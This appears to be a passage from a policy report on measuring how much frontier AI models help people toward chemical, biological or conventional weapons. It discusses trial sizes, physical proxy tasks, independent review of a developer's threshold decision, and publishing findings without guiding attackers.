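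There are also signs that trained people seek this kind of help. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the stronger claim that the scientists used the models to develop such weapons. The wording CBS quotes is more cautious, and blocking an account doesn't show what its owner intended or whether the model made a difference. Still, evaluators have good reason to include experienced people, and also teams, since groups ran most of the weapons programmes with a documented history.

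### Whole projects and physical work

Tests of single steps are cheap and show where a model is improving. They can't show whether anyone would complete the whole process, because the model may improve steps that were never the obstacle and because errors accumulate. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 itself "misses how errors compound across a multi-step program." An evaluation should therefore follow the same people through a connected series of tasks and report how many finish and how far the others get. Active Site's trial showed that multiplying success rates from separate tests is a poor substitute for this.

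At least some of the tasks in an uplift evaluation should be physical. The evaluations of chemical and biological risk in the Mythos 5.1 card all took place on paper or on computers. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests may not capture how people use models in real research, and it plans to retire one test of DNA design because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. Physical experiments can reveal faults in a written plan that both its author and the graders missed, and proxy tasks like Active Site's are enough to do this.

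Physical trials are slow and may not be necessary for every model. A model that doesn't help people on written tests is unlikely to help them much in the laboratory, so evaluators can use written tests to decide when a physical trial is worth running.

### How many people a trial needs

Following people through a whole project creates a statistical problem, because few of them finish. Statisticians plan a trial around its power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

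n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and 80% power. If AI raises success from 5% to 10%, the square is 7.84, the sum in square brackets is 0.1375 and the last term is 0.0025, so the trial needs 432 people in each group, or 864 in all.

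| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 40% | 80% | about 20 |

AI doubles the success rate in every row, but detecting this takes a trial more than 100 times as large in the first row as in the last. The hardest tasks, which most resemble a real project, are therefore the most expensive to study. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant ($1.9 million for 153 people). At that rate, a trial of 864 people would cost nearly $11 million, though some costs would not grow with the number of participants.

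Evaluators can test for uplift more cheaply by choosing a proxy task that more people finish, or by measuring how long each person takes and how many steps they complete. Times and step counts are useful only if faster early progress leads to more completions.

Experts are scarce and differ greatly from one another, so evaluators can compare each expert's performance with and without AI. Each participant does one task with AI and a different but equally difficult one without it, and half of them start with AI. To detect a change in working time of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, a trial with two separate groups needs about 63 people in each, or 126 in total. If a person's times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, comparing people with themselves cuts the total to 63 × (1 − 0.6), or about 26. The drawback is that someone who uses AI first may learn things from it that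 help on the second task, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

A trial that is too small can still be informative if its organisers report the whole range of effects consistent with the data, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Time, computing power and new models

People and models both do better with more time, so a short test may understate what they can do. A team planning a real attack would not have to stop after 16 hours. For a model, the limits are the length of the test and the number of tokens, the small units of text that it reads and writes. Evaluators should raise these limits until scores stop improving, or at least publish how scores change as the limits rise.

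Evaluators should also fix problems with the software around the model. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, teams using Mythos 5.2 had significant trouble with particular products and tools. Such faults lower the measured uplift for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, and the developer may fix them within weeks.

The version tested also matters. Experts who probed Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier version without its usual safety training, because the finished model's refusals could have hidden its capabilities. Anthropic suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in the earlier version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. A developer can check for such a difference by giving both versions the same few harmless tasks.

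Results go out of date quickly. Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, far less time than a trial like Active Site's takes. Anthropic already omits slow evaluations for models that do not advance the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reports that the two models differed only modestly on chemical and biological risks. Reserving large trials for clear advances makes sense, but small gains can add up, so a developer should also run one after a set period, even if no single model seems to justify it. Between large trials, repeating a small, fixed set of physical tasks would show whether the last result still holds.

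### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably did not reach CB-2. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because they saw only what Anthropic chose to publish and found parts of it insufficient.

They first objected that the decision depended heavily on the subjective judgement of a few people. There may have been fewer than ten experts in all, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Small panels are a particular problem when testing whether anyone can get a rare insight from a model. If one expert in five could do so, a panel of three would miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and a panel of ten about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ = 11%).

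The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. In this test, people and models studied a small set of measurements of RNA sequences, then predicted the results for other sequences and designed new ones. People had up to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers compared that cost with the wages of scientists in the field and estimated that people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

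Although money is a rough way to compare a person with a program, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts at prediction beat the best of 57 people. But when Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports of earlier attempts, its scores improved on every measure, which suggests the reviewers were right to worry. The reports may have helped more than the extra time and tokens, so the reviewers' request for scores at several budgets is still reasonable.

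Their most serious criticism was that no independent organisation had checked the conclusion. Outsiders contributed to the evaluation. For example, the company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test, and independent experts graded the team exercise. But none of them was responsible for deciding whether the evidence as a whole supported Anthropic's judgement.

Such checks already exist for another risk, the automation of AI research. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 for this ability before its release. METR received no payment and drafted the summary, although Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR (2026) also produced two reviews of part of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the original text and one that anticipated changes to it, so readers can compare them and see whether the criticism had any effect. A biosecurity organisation with access to the unpublished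 data could do the same for CB-2.

### Conventional weapons and hardware

None of the three companies has published a threshold for help with conventional weapons or with making hardware work together. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, has a similar scope. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

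Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields of concern that include robotics and weapons development. But Anthropic tests for this by asking whether a model could replace its own research staff or has doubled the pace of the company's AI progress, so a model could become very good at building machines without meeting either test.

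Developers do test harmless engineering skills, as in Anthropic's experiments with robot dogs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These results advertise what the model can do but do not measure how much it helps a defined group compared with a baseline, and no safeguard depends on them.

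The gap may exist partly because the frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, which one small drone can't cause. Help with hardware is also hard to separate from ordinary engineering, which developers want their models to do well. As a result, published evaluations provide almost no evidence about how much AI helps with systems integration and testing, which delayed missile programmes for years. The lack of results doesn't show whether that help is small or large.

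A harmless trial could supply some of the missing evidence. Organisers might ask teams with and without AI to build a machine that sorts recycling, using parts from several manufacturers. They would record how long each team took to find out why the parts interfered with one another, and how many times in a row the finished machine worked, since a team can get a machine to run once by luck. A stationary machine is enough to test whether a team can make the parts work together, and the results would not help anyone build a weapon.

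### Publishing results without guiding attackers

An evaluation that finds the steps where people fail helps those who design safeguards, but an attacker could also use a detailed account to decide where to concentrate. If nothing were published, however, outsiders could not check a developer's claims, and exaggerated stories about how easy these weapons are might go uncorrected. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons grew partly from such stories.

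Most of what readers need to judge a risk is safe to publish. They need to know who took part, what the baseline was, how many people finished, how uncertain the result is and which rule the developer used to reach its decision. They can judge the risk without knowing exactly which mistake ruined an attempt or how to correct it. Anthropic roughly follows this approach in its description of Mythos 5.1, naming broad weaknesses in the model, such as overconfident estimates, without listing the errors in any weapons scenario.

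Choosing a harmless proxy task can also reduce the problem. Researchers can report failures more fully from a trial with harmless bacteria or a recycling machine than from an exercise about weapons, though they should still consider whether a detailed finding would carry over to weapons. For exercises that involve weapons, the developer can give the full record to independent reviewers and government specialists under strict confidentiality, and let the reviewers publish their own conclusion. The public would then have to trust the reviewers about the details, so the developer should have no power to change their conclusion and should disclose who paid them.
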